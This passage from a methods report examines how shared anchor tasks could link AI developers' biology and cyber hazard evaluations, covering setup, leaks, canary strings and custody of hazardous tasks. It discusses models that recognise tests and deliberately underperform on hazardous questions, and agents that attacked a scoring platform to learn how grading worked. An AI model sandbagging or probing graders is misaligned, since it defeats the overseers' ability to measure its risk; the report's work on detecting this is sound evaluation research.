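The number of attempts has by far the largest effect. If only Model 2's developer counts the best of five, the weaker model appears to lead by 1.60 logits. The figures assume that attempts are independent. In practice, a model that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again, so extra attempts would help less. Agreeing on a rule doesn't completely remove the distortion. If both developers count the best of five, the apparent lead more than doubles, because the Rasch formula describes single attempts. Developers should therefore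 record every attempt at an anchor and calculate the success rate from all of them.

Refusals are harder to deal with, because a model that declines to answer a question about a pathogen may be unable to answer it, or its safeguards may have blocked an answer it could have given. Counting refusals as failures treats both cases as inability. Leaving refused tasks out is not much better, because they are probably the most hazardous ones, and the remaining anchors would no longer represent the suite. Dropping 6 of 30 anchors would also raise the standard error of the model's estimated ability from 0.37 to 0.41 logits. For a test of what a model could do without its safeguards, the most direct solution is to switch the safeguards off. If a developer switches them off only for its own tasks, its model will look weaker on the anchors than on those tasks.

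A lenient grader helps the weaker model more, because that model gives more wrong answers for the grader to accept. In the table, the stronger model's lead falls from 0.85 to 0.73 logits when both developers use a lenient grader. Lenient grading is a particular risk for long-form answers on laboratory work, because two experts, or two AI graders, can reasonably disagree about whether an incomplete protocol should pass.

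### What to fix for the anchors

Developers do not need to run their whole test suites the same way. The National Research Council's *Embedding Questions* (1999) examined the similar problem of placing common questions in different American states' tests. Differences in context, timing and administration can make results on those questions impossible to compare. The council described an approach that may avoid these problems while letting states run their own material differently, as long as nobody compares the states' scores on that material.

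An AI anchor block could follow the same principle. For a common run of the anchors, developers would have to agree on:

- the scaffold, the tools and whether the model has internet access
- the instructions and the format in which the model has to give its answer
- a fresh session and a clean environment for every attempt
- the limits on time and text for each task, and how to count a task that reaches the limit
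- the number of attempts, with a record of each one
- the state of the safeguards, with refusals recorded separately from wrong answers
- the grader and its marking instructions, including the exact version if the grader is an AI model

Each developer would also have to report the model version and settings, such as how much the model reasons before it answers. These can't be the same across developers, because their models differ, but each developer must use the same version and settings for the anchors and its own tasks.

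A common setup can still favor some models over others. If a company has trained its model with its own tools, the model may do worse with an unfamiliar scaffold, while a rival's model may happen to suit it. The common run compares the models under one set of conditions, but it doesn't show the most that each can do, which is what matters for the hazard. The international network's guidance mentioned earlier accepts different prompts when the purpose is to find that maximum.

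Fixing the anchors' setup also creates a problem for the link. The calculation works out a suite's difficulty from the gap between the model's scores on the anchors and on the developer's own tasks, so both need to be run under the same conditions. Suppose Model 1 solves 50% of the anchors in the common setup, and 60% of suite 1 with its developer's better scaffold, which raises its measured ability by 0.5 logits. The calculation gives suite 1 a difficulty of −0.41, but in the common setup its difficulty would be 0.09, because part of the 60% came from the scaffold.

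Model 2's predicted score on suite 1 then depends on the setup. The earlier estimate of 39% would be right if Model 2 could use developer 1's scaffold and gained as much from it. In the common setup, Model 2 would solve only 28%. An analyst who did not know about the scaffold could not choose between the two figures.

Each developer could avoid this by running the anchors twice, once in the common setup and once in the setup it uses for its own tasks. The first run compares the models on equal terms, and the second shows where the developer's own tasks fall relative to the anchors. The difference between the two runs shows how much the developer's methods add. Suppose Model 1 rises from 50% to 62% in its developer's setup and Model 2 rises from 30% to 50%. Model 1's lead then falls from 0.85 to 0.49 logits, because developer 2's methods add more. The 0.85 figure is the relevant one for comparing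 the underlying models, and the 0.49 figure for judging the hazard.

Running every anchor in both setups doubles the number of runs, which is a particular burden when tasks are long. With 30 anchors, five models and ten attempts at each, the total rises from 1,500 to 3,000. Running only the newest model in both setups would take fewer runs, but it assumes that the setup affects older models similarly. This is risky for scaffolds, since newer models may make better use of tools.

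### Anchors that a model can recognise

Students who know that an external anchor doesn't count towards their exam score may not try as hard on it. *Raising the Stakes of Test Administration* (1993) describes a similar criticism of NAEP as a whole, that it underestimates what students can do because the results have no consequences for them, their teachers or their schools. The usual precaution is to disguise the anchor as an ordinary section of the exam. If only one group saw through the disguise, the difference in effort would look like a difference in ability.

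An AI model does not save effort on a section that won't count, but it may behave differently if it detects a test. Current models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and some write in their reasoning that a task looks like an evaluation. When researchers instructed models to do badly on hazardous questions, the models could do so while answering other questions normally. These experiments show that models can underperform selectively, but not how often they do so without being asked.

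Anchor tasks could be easy to recognise. If one group of experts writes all of them, the tasks may share a house style, with similar opening instructions, file names, lengths or ways of submitting an answer. A fixed common setup makes the anchors comparable between developers, but it also makes them easier to recognise, because their scaffold and instructions then differ from those of the developer's other tasks.

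The effect on the link would depend on where the model underperforms. Suppose Model 1 recognises the anchors and deliberately fails a fifth of those it could have solved, so its score on them falls from 50% to 40%. Its lead over Model 2 shrinks from 0.85 to 0.44 logits, and its predicted score on suite 2 falls from 78% to 70%. Its score on suite 1, its own suite, stays at 60%, so the calculation underestimates how hard suite 1 is.

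If Model 1 deliberately fails a fifth of its own tasks too, its apparent lead is still 0.44 logits, because with only one model per suite, the anchor scores alone determine the lead. Disguising the anchors can prevent a model from treating them differently, but it can't stop the model from underperforming on everything that looks like a test. If both models underperformed by the same number of logits, the gap between them would be correct, but both would look less capable than they are.

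To disguise the anchors, a developer could mix them with a random sample of its own tasks, run in the common setup. The instructions and scaffold would then not reveal which tasks were shared. This would also make the link less ambiguous, because the sample would show how hard the developer's suite is in the common setup. However, differences in the tasks themselves, such as a characteristic way of describing a laboratory, could still reveal the anchors.

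Before the main run, a developer can check whether the anchors can be told apart from its own tasks. It could take 30 anchors and 30 of its own tasks, remove the labels and have a model sort them into two groups after seeing a few examples of each. Guessing would put about 30 of the 60 in the right group, and 38 or more correct would be unlikely by chance. The sorting model should run on the developer's own computers, since using an outside service would expose the secret tasks. A score near 30 would mean only that this model, with these examples, could not find a difference, and a stronger model might still find one.

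The test can't be applied to the developer's staff, who need to know which tasks are anchors in order to run and report them. Staff may have reasons to prefer a low score, and even if they don't, they may spend more time fixing faults in their own tasks than in someone else's. The rule on attempts and failures should therefore also cover technical faults, for example by allowing a rerun only when the environment crashes and requiring a record of every rerun.

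Comparing results across several models gives a further check. Suppose a developer's own suite was about 0.4 logits easier than the anchors for each of its four older models, but is 0.8 logits easier for the newest. The newest model may be underperforming on the anchors, or its training may have covered the subjects of the developer's own tasks. With ten attempts at each of 30 anchors and one at each of 300 own tasks, the newest model's gap would have a standard error of about 0.16 logits from chance alone, so a change of 0.4 would be hard to attribute to luck. Finding the cause would take other evidence, such as the model's written reasoning on the anchors or its results on the same anchors in a different style.

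The developer could create that second version by rewriting some anchors to look like ordinary requests. It would run both versions in the same setup and compare the success rates, as NAEP did with its two versions in 1988. If the model did clearly better on the realistic version, one explanation would be that it recognized the other version as a test, although the rewriting might also have made the tasks easier. An difference in difficulty would be less likely if a set of older models did equally well on both versions.

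## How shared tasks leak into training, and what a leak does to the link

A model may do well on an anchor because its training data contained the question and the answer, or because its developer trained it on very similar questions. The anchor is then easier for that model than for an equally able one from another company, and the linking calculation counts this advantage as ability. A developer that knows the anchors could also lower its model's score, and may have a reason to if the model is near a safety threshold.

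### Three kinds of secrecy

Secrecy from the public keeps the tasks off the web, where AI companies collect training data, and away from people who might misuse the hazardous ones. Secrecy from the developers keeps the tasks and answers from staff who could train a model on them. A task is secret from the model if it is not in the model's training data and the model cannot access it during the test. The link depends only on secrecy from the model, which is easier to preserve if the public and the developers don't know the tasks either.

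A task can be secret in one way and not in another. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard math problems, is almost entirely hidden from the public, but OpenAI has seen many of its problems and solutions. A task posted publicly online is new to a model whose training ended before the task appeared, as long as the model can't search the web.

An anchor block can't be fully secret from developers that run it on their own computers. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard*, a 2025 position paper, argues that the field should treat a test as leaked once someone has put it online or sent it to a model over a network. By that standard, most secret tests have leaked by the end of their first use. For a link, the more useful question is whether the exposure has changed how often the model succeeds.

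### What four leaked anchors do

Model 1 from the worked example solves half of the 20 anchors. If four of them leak into its training data, it solves all four and half of the other 16, so its anchor score rises from 50% to 60%. A score of 50% corresponds to 0 logits and a score of 60% to ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41, so the model looks 0.41 logits more able than it is.

The error then spreads to tasks that never leaked. Model 1 scored 60% on its own suite, which puts the suite's difficulty 0.41 logits below the model's ability. If the estimate of that ability is 0.41 logits too high, the estimated difficulty of every task in the suite will be too high by the same amount.

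In the opposite case, the developer filters only the topics of four anchors out of the training data, or trains the model not to answer questions about them. The model then solves none of those four and half of the rest, so it scores 40% on the anchors overall.

| | No leak | Four anchors leaked | Four anchors trained away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1's anchor score | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| Model 1's lead over Model 2 (logits) | 0.85 | 1.25 | 0.44 |
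| Difficulty of suite 1 (logits) | −0.41 | 0.00 | −0.81 |
| Model 1's predicted score on suite 2 | 78% | 84% | 70% |
| Model 2's predicted score on suite 1 | 39% | 30% | 49% |

The case in the last column has the same effect on the lead as a model deliberately failing a fifth of the anchors it could solve. Removing hazardous knowledge can be a sensible safety measure, and when the removal is broad, the anchor results should reflect it. If a developer filters out all of virology, its model does know less virology. The link goes wrong only when the filter affects the anchors more than the rest of the subject.

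Safeguards can also affect some tasks more than others. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes tests of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model whose safeguards refused flagged questions or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI recorded a score of 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions and 56% when they were counted as failures. Vals AI's overall index, which covers many other subjects, dropped only from 75.1% to 74.9%. Nearly all of an effect like this would fall on a biology anchor block.

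Leaks help weak models most. If a share f of the anchors leaks, a score of P becomes P + f × (1 − P). With a fifth of the anchors leaked, a model that solves 10% of them without the leak would score 28%, a gain of 1.25 logits. A model that solves 90% would score 92%, a gain of 0.25 logits. A leak that reaches every developer therefore doesn't cancel out. If Models 1 and 2 had both seen the same four anchors, they would score 60% and 44%, and Model 1's lead would shrink from 0.85 to 0.65 logits.

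Making ten attempts at each anchor would reduce the typical error from 0.64 to 0.22 logits, but the comparison would still be wrong by 0.41. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. If four anchors leaked and the developer trained the model to stop solving four others, Model 1 would still score 50%, although eight of its 20 results would be misleading.

Researchers disagree about how much leaks change comparisons. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) studied 20 benchmarks and found that some base models, which have not yet had their final training, could reproduce complete questions and reference answers. Giving no credit for those questions lowered some models' scores substantially and changed their ranking. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) reaches the more reassuring conclusion in its title. Even if it is right, a link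 needs more than an unchanged ranking because it has to estimate how far apart two models are.

### Publication

The clearest case of a leak through publication is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a bug description and the unrepaired code, and hidden tests check its solution. The problems and the original repairs are on the web.

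In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, the company describes how it looked for signs that models had trained on them:

1. It gave GPT-5 each problem's ID, description and original repair, and told it to find out what another model knew about the problem.
2. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview over 15 turns, changing its approach as it went.
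3. A judge model rated how much specific new information each answer contained. In the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the information away.

For some problems, each of the three models could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description. Gemini 3 Flash did so given only the problem's ID. The audit shows that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how many or how much this raised their scores.

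OpenAI had already noticed that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one required a parameter that the task description didn't mention, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced that parameter.

The benchmark also had faults that lowered scores. OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. Many of the tests rejected correct repairs. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too.

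Experts would write anchor tasks specially, so the tasks would not start out on the web, but they could get there by mistake or through reporting. The reporting standard for biology and chemistry tests calls for an example question, which for an anchor block should be a retired one. Filters that remove test questions from training data offer only partial protection. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier work in which reworded questions often got past string-matching filters. Someone who described an anchor online in their own words could therefore leak it without any filter catching it.

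### Staff who know the tasks

OpenAI commissioned the first 300 FrontierMath problems, and many of the mathematicians who wrote them did not know this. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, published in January 2025 after contributors raised concerns, states that OpenAI owns the problems and has access to them and their solutions. The exception is a holdout set of 50 problems that Epoch AI was still completing, which OpenAI would receive without the solutions. Epoch AI needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

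Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu wrote in the discussion of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that Epoch and OpenAI had a verbal agreement not to use the material for training. He also said OpenAI fully supported the holdout set. This doesn't suggest that OpenAI trained on the problems, but outsiders had little more than a promise to rely on until the holdout set was ready. If an anchor block had the same arrangement, one developer would know the tasks used to compare it with its rivals.

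Staff can also tune a model to the anchor tasks without training it on them. If they see which anchors it fails, they can add training data on those subjects. Or they can train it on many tasks of the same type, which may raise its anchor scores even if no secret task has leaked.

ARC-AGI, a series of tests from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, may be an example of a leak. In its first two versions, a model has to work out the rule that turns one grid of coloured cells into another. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's own colour code in its reasoning, although the test software supplies only numbers and never mentions ARC or colours. The foundation's researchers concluded that ARC data were well represented in the model, but they could not tell whether this was accidental or intentional, or how much it helped. Training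 on the public tasks can raise scores on the private ones because the two sets are so similar.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports similar hints about a newer model from another private test, Witness, a set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Claude Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, the third version of the ARC test, and did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on one genre of puzzle. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results do not rule out broader gains in reasoning. Results from an anchor block whose tasks all followed one format would be ambiguous in the same way.

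### Logged prompts

When outsiders test a company's model over the internet, the tasks pass through the company's computers, which may store them. ARC Prize uses a separate "semi-private" set for such tests and reserves its private set for its competition and a few trusted parties. The foundation requires companies to agree to keep none of the data, but it calls the set semi-private because it acknowledges that some tasks may still leak over time.

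Anthropic kept all prompts and answers from Claude Fable 5 for 30 days, so ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on the model rather than hand over its private tasks on those terms. ARC Prize has since listed results for a later version, Claude Fable 5.2.

Developers that run anchors in-house would store them in their own logs unless they switched logging off. A team that later used old logs as training data could leak the anchors without knowing they were there. Developers would need to mark the anchor runs and keep them out of training data, or delete them once the analyst had the results.

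### Searching during the run

A model with web access can find a question that was never in its training data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, examined this on six sets of medical questions. Deep research agents are AI systems that search the web repeatedly before they answer. The researchers distinguished three kinds of leak, in which a search turns up:

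- pages that belong to a benchmark or an exam site, without anything more specific
- the question's wording or its source text, but no answer
- both the question and the answer

On MedMCQA, an older benchmark, the main agent tested found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. It got about 97% of those right, compared with 84% of the questions for which it had found only benchmark pages. On the biology and chemistry questions of another benchmark, such leaks raised scores by up to an estimated 4%. The estimate assumes that questions with and without leaks were equally difficult.

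A secret anchor shouldn't have an answer on the web, but a model that searches the web for help may expose the task. Its query usually includes part of the question, and the search company receives it. ARC Prize switches off web search during its tests for this reason.

Agentic tasks can leak through the test environment, for example if the model can access the grading program or a file containing the answer. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated a case in which AI agents under test attacked an outside platform. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the scoring worked, and less at stealing answers. A model that knows how a grader works can pass without the ability the task was meant to test.

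*Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) describes a way to check whether a model uses information it finds during a run. The researchers supply the correct value in some runs and a matched incorrect one in others, then check whether the results follow the correct one. Developers could do the same with a few of their own tasks. The check would not detect leaks from training, since the model would have that knowledge in every run.

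### Why developers may prefer a low score

A student who sees exam questions in advance gets a better mark, so exam boards mainly look for scores that are too high. AI companies also have a reason to want high scores on general benchmarks, because high scores help sell their products. Chollet and colleagues mention the common criticism that companies train to the test for marketing.

A high score on a hazard test can lead to stronger safeguards, a later release or restricted access, so developers have an incentive to get low scores. Accidental leaks raise scores, so checks have to look for errors in both directions. The concern about low scores is based on incentives; the leaks described above all involve scores that were probably too high.

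The incentives can also conflict within a single test. OpenAI writes that tracking coding abilities is an important part of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified were also a standard part of product announcements. If the benchmark leaked into training, a model would look better to customers and possibly more dangerous under OpenAI's policy.

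A developer can bias a hazard score without cheating. If the anchor score is surprisingly high, staff have a reason to look for leaks and ask for suspect tasks to be removed. They have less reason to investigate a low score. Suppose Model 1 solves 10 of 20 anchors and its developer gets two of the solved ones removed as leaked. Its score falls from 50% to 44% (8 of 18), and its estimated ability falls by 0.22 logits, even if neither task had leaked.

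The rule for removing an anchor should therefore be set before the results are known, and someone other than the developer should apply it. It should cover anchors that a model unexpectedly fails as well as those it unexpectedly solves.

### SecureBio's practices

SecureBio, whose virology test several developers use, has published the practices it follows when it assesses models for biosecurity risks. Against leaks, SecureBio takes the following measures:

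- It keeps holdout tasks that it shares with no outside organisation, and regularly compares models' results on these with their results on its other tasks.
- It adds canary strings, unique markers that make leaked text easy to find, and checks whether tasks have reached the public domain.
- For the private tests it runs on behalf of developers, it withholds solutions and scoring information.
- It reports only overall results, so developers can't see which tasks to work on.
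- It forbids companies to train on any part of its tests.

Other practices protect against scores that are too low. SecureBio asks for versions of the model without safety filters or safety training, and states which versions it was able to test. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information from a public report, but can't have results removed to hide what a model can do. SecureBio also publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's when disclosure is appropriate.

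These descriptions of SecureBio's measures include no data on how many leaks the measures have caught or prevented. The measures also suit an outside tester better than developers who run an anchor block themselves. A developer that grades its own model needs the solutions. Keeping the solutions from the developer would require sending the model's answers elsewhere for grading, which raises the question of who should hold the tasks.

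If a task's solutions are withheld, a company can still train on it by paying experts to solve it, though this costs more. FrontierMath problems typically take a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days, so a full set of solutions would be expensive, but a large company could afford it.

Reporting only overall results has a similar limit, because a developer that gets many overall scores can still choose which to report. Suppose it tests ten equally able versions of a model that each solve half the anchors on average. With 20 anchors and one attempt at each, the lowest of the ten scores would typically be about 33%. Reporting only that score would make the model look 0.7 logits weaker. Developers should therefore name the version before the test and disclose every scored run. ARC Prize similarly tells companies not to use its tests as a development tool.

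The analyst who links the suites still needs the result for each task. The two needs are compatible if the analyst gets the full results and the developer gets only the totals.

### Canary strings

The first widely used canary string was a long random code in the files of BIG-bench, a large public benchmark from 2022. Companies could search their training data for the code and remove any document that contained it. A model that can reproduce the code has probably trained on text that included it. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025), a survey, points out that filtering works only if companies look for the string and act on it. A company that wanted the benchmark in its training data could leave those documents in.

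Even well-meaning companies don't always filter by canary. According to *Reasons to care about canary strings*, GPT-4, several Claude models and Gemini 3 Pro could reproduce the BIG-bench canary string. Google instead filters out text that contains benchmark questions. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini's training argued that this is stronger, since it also catches questions copied without the string. The post's author thinks it is weaker, because it misses documents about benchmarks whose questions aren't in the filter.

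Canaries suit secret anchors better than Google's method, which requires the text of the questions, because a developer can filter out documents containing a canary without seeing the task. The custodian could also put a different canary in each developer's copy, which would help trace a leak to its source.

A canary string inside the prompt would reveal the test to the model. Developers would therefore have to put the string in the surrounding files, and a log of the prompts alone would then contain the task without the string. They could solve this by adding the string to the log entry after the run.

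### Comparing exposed tasks with a holdout set

If a model does much better on exposed tasks than on equally difficult holdout tasks, the exposed tasks have probably leaked. If it does much worse, its developer may have suppressed exactly those topics, or the model may have detected that the tasks were a test.

*GIM* (2026) found no sign of a leak when it estimated the ability of 47 model configurations twice, once from the benchmark's public tasks and once from its private ones. The two sets of estimates correlated at about 0.97, and for most models the difference was well within the margin of error. No model stood out as doing better on the public tasks than on the private ones.

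A small anchor block would give a much less certain result. With 20 exposed anchors and 20 holdout tasks that earlier models found equally hard, each attempted ten times, the difference between the two sets would have a standard error of about 0.24 logits. This assumes that results also vary from task to task by 0.4 logits, as before. The four-anchor leak would raise the difference to 0.41 logits, or 1.7 standard errors, which is suspicious but not conclusive. With only one attempt per task, the standard error would be 0.64 logits, and the comparison would be almost useless.

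Similar scores on the exposed and secret tasks don't prove that the exposed tasks are clean, because the model may have trained on both sets. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) compared three models on development and test questions from a language benchmark. One, mDeBERTa, got every English development question right but only 89% of the test questions, which fits its documented training on the development data. Another, XLM-R-large, got almost every question right in both sets but scored only 52% on languages where no data had leaked. The researchers suspect that it had trained on both sets but couldn't confirm this.

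ARC Prize watches the gap between its public and semi-private scores for the same reason. A narrowing gap can mean that the semi-private tasks are becoming as exposed as the public ones, or that models have improved. If a model scores 80% on one set and 70% on the other, the gap is 0.54 logits. If a better model scores 98% on the first set, the same gap in logits puts it at 96.6% on the second, so the gap in percentage points shrinks from 10 to 1.4. Analysts should therefore compare the sets in logits.

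Regular testing also gradually exposes holdout tasks, because they pass through the developer's computers each time a tester runs them on a model over the internet. The developer can prevent this by keeping no logs or by letting the tester run the model elsewhere.

### What rotation costs

A custodian can limit the damage from leaks by replacing anchors regularly. ARC Prize releases a new version of its benchmark about once a year, partly because older sets become more exposed. It may sometimes have to release one sooner, even without a leak. The ARC-AGI-3 results page listed a score of 100% by 17 November 2026, about eight months after the benchmark's release.

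NAEP's experience in 1986 shows why frequent changes make progress harder to measure. If a custodian replaces the older half of a block of 20 anchors every year, models tested in consecutive years share only ten anchors, and none of the original anchors are left after two years. Comparing this year's model with one from four years ago then requires four separate links.

With ten attempts per anchor and the same 0.4-logit variation as before, each link has an error of 0.31 logits. The errors are independent, so over four links they combine to 0.62 logits, or about 15 percentage points near a 50% success rate. A single comparison on an unchanged block of 20 anchors would have an error of 0.22 logits.

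Frequent rotation could do more harm than a moderate leak, because the extra uncertainty it adds is larger than the 0.41-logit bias from four leaked anchors. However, errors from rotation are random, whereas leaks usually favour particular models, and a developer can learn to exploit them.

AI developers can avoid most of this loss by running their older models on the new anchors, so that the old and new models share a full block again. This works as long as the developer has kept the old models and those models can solve some of the new tasks. The extra runs also create more chances for the new anchors to leak.

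Replacing only the anchors that show signs of a leak would preserve more continuity, but it depends on detecting the leaks. Correcting errors in tasks can also break continuity. When Epoch AI updated FrontierMath in June 2026, it addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so scores from before and after the update don't come from quite the same test.

### Finding anchors that have drifted

An anchor has drifted if its difficulty relative to the other anchors has changed. A leaked task becomes easier for the models that have seen it, while a task on a topic that a developer has trained out of its models becomes harder for them. Results on individual anchors can reveal drift even when the average looks normal.

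If a model should solve an anchor half the time, it would succeed in all ten of ten attempts by chance about once in 1,000 cases. If the anchor is one logit easier for that model than expected, the chance rises to about one in 23. With 20 anchors, one perfect score is therefore weak evidence of a leak, while four perfect scores would be hard to explain without one. The same reasoning applies to ten failures in ten.

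It is less reliable to compare models trained before an anchor could have leaked with models trained after, using the methods for finding tasks that favour one group. The newer models are also more capable, as *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* points out, and this is hard to separate from the effect of a leak. The study instead gave each model every question in two forms, the original and a paraphrase that tests the same skill. A model that has memorised the original should do better on it than on the paraphrase. This method would miss a model that had learned the solution and not just the wording. For a secret anchor, the paraphrase would also be another hazardous text to protect.

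Any drift check needs reference tasks that have stayed the same. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) needed a similar reference to find questions whose difficulty changed in translation. It used the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages, which avoided assuming that models were equally able in every language. A custodian could choose its most stable anchors in the same way, but this fails if most of the anchors have leaked, because the clean ones then look too hard.

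Analysts can also look for unusual patterns in a single model's answers. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which fitted item response models to the results of 192 AI models on eight safety benchmarks, notes that item response models can flag answers that suggest cheating or carelessness. An AI model that solves several of the hardest anchors but misses easier ones may have seen the hard ones in training. It may also be refusing some questions or underperforming on purpose, so the analyst would have to read its answers to the anchors it unexpectedly solved or missed.

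## Who may hold and run hazardous shared tasks

If an anchor leaks into training data, a custodian (the body that stores the anchors and controls access to them) can retire it to prevent further damage to the link. If the anchor also contains hazardous knowledge, the leak may help someone cause harm, even after the task is retired. The custodian therefore has to limit which people can read these tasks, as well as which models are exposed to them.

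### What an anchor can give away

Biosecurity specialists call a risk that comes from spreading true information an information hazard. An anchor block for biology can create one in several ways:

- **The task text.** A question about a failed experiment may name the method, the materials and the point where the work went wrong. Each fact may be in the literature, but the question brings them together.
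- **The answer and grading guide.** These are usually more hazardous than the question, because an expert has already worked out what to do next. A good grading guide also lists the mistakes to avoid.
- **Results for each task.** They show which model helps with which step, and so which model a malicious person should use.
- **The choice of tasks.** Experts pick tasks that reflect their threat model, meaning their view of who might attack, by what route, and where the attempt would probably fail. Someone who reads the whole block can work backwards to that view.

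The better the anchors represent a suite, the more their selection reveals about the experts' concerns. Thirty well-chosen anchors are close to a summary of those concerns, whereas a suite of 300 tasks also contains a lot of routine material.

Models also produce hazardous text during the test. If a developer runs five models ten times on each of 30 anchors and the models succeed half the time, its logs will contain about 750 correct answers. Withholding the official solutions does little good if the developer keeps those logs.

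Cyber tasks can be safer to share than biology tasks because software flaws can be fixed. Anthropic's Firefox test used flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in the next version, so a leak would have helped attackers only against users who had not updated. A hazardous biology task may stay hazardous for decades because biology has no equivalent of a software update.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

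An industry body of AI developers has proposed rules for who may see what. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), sorted the information from biology evaluations into three tiers:

| Tier | Who may see it | What belongs in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, general methods, models tested, harmless example tasks, overall results |
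| 2 | Trusted networks, including government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers and key vendors | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis, ways of enhancing the model |
| 3 | Parties responsible for guarding against the model's risks, such as its developer or, where appropriate, a government agency | Specific weaknesses of a model, training data, private datasets |

The tiers are precautionary. Information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that this won't create a hazard.

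Information about a single anchor would span all three tiers. Only the overall score is clearly Tier 1. The anchor's text and solution are part of a private dataset, which puts them in Tier 3. The Forum would restrict any example task that specifies hazardous information to Tier 2 or 3. Results for each task resemble the detailed analysis in Tier 2, but move to Tier 3 if they expose an exploitable weakness. The threat model behind the block belongs in Tier 2, though the Forum would keep threat models for the gravest attacks mostly private.

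Tier 3 is a problem for an anchor block because the Forum thinks the risks of sharing Tier 3 information outweigh the benefits, even within trusted networks. A rival that runs the same anchors on its own model might count as a party responsible for guarding against risks, but the Forum treats this kind of sharing as an exception. A shared anchor block would depend on a footnote in which the Forum writes that evaluators, including those inside AI companies, may consider sharing private datasets through trusted networks such as the Forum itself.

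The Forum also lets the tier depend on the result. Some experts it consulted want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability, while a developer whose model has crossed a threshold may keep most details private. This is sensible for a single report, but it would undermine a link between developers' tests. The analyst would get full data on the weaker model and little on the stronger one, when the comparison mattered most. Before testing, developers would therefore have to agree on what the analyst will receive, regardless of the scores.

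Even the overall scores carry some risk, since a linked scale would rank models by how much they could help an attacker. The Forum advises against drawing attention to especially vulnerable models, but accepts naming a model that is already public. Companies already publish scores on the same virology test, so readers can roughly work out a ranking, and a linked scale would make it more precise.

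### The Virology Capabilities Test

Several competing developers already use that virology test, VCT, which is restricted. SecureBio collected more than 500 questions for it from 68 virologists, who based them on problems from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 322 questions remained after SecureBio dropped those that non-experts could answer with a web search. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

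SecureBio dealt with part of the hazard by excluding from the test a small portion of virology that it judged too hazardous. Every technique the test covers is a standard method that researchers use daily for beneficial work. SecureBio notes that the test does not measure hazardousness as such.

SecureBio announced no access terms when it introduced the test. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), both directors at SecureBio, write in *2025 in Review* that the organization licenses evaluations to multiple frontier developers, but they do not list the tests or the conditions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have cited SecureBio's evaluations in their model cards or risk frameworks.

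SecureBio withholds the solutions to private tests that it runs itself. It may also change or decline an evaluation if a company's protections against harmful use are inadequate. SecureBio says its procedures would prevent harmful misuse even if a company broke its contract, but does not explain how. According to an undated FAQ, SecureBio was stricter with one of its benchmark projects, withholding the data from AI developers entirely because the test was meant for governments and nonprofits.

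The companies held the same VCT questions but ran them in different formats, so their scores are not comparable. SecureBio avoids this problem on its public dashboard by running every model with the same configuration. It also combines the results into a Bio Capabilities Index, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The index compares models but does not measure how hard any developer's own suite is. Measuring that would require the developer to run some of the same model versions on its suite and give an analyst the scores.

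### A working group that cannot see the tasks

Evaluators in different countries have the same difficulty comparing results. To address it, NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, have brought together evaluators from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States. Their working group develops methods for comparing biological capability tests across organisations and borders, but excludes shared secret tasks. SecureBio gives the group technical advice.

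According to NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, members may present only information that is already lawfully public. They must not share exact prompts, and the group will not request or exchange non-public benchmark content, evaluation data or results. Removing names from restricted material does not make it acceptable. Under these rules, members could not hold an anchor block or discuss whether a particular anchor was good.

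The group can still settle much of what an anchor run would need. It plans to identify which settings evaluators must keep the same and which differences they must report. One of its examples is a model's reasoning effort, which can change a score but which evaluators do not always report. The group may also outline study designs for organisations to carry out independently.

Anchors that each country wrote to a common specification would not link the countries' results, because two sets written to the same specification can still differ in difficulty, just as two developers' suites do. A calibration panel of downloadable models fits the rules better, since organisations would publish only total scores and no task would cross a border. But such models may fail nearly all of the hardest tasks.

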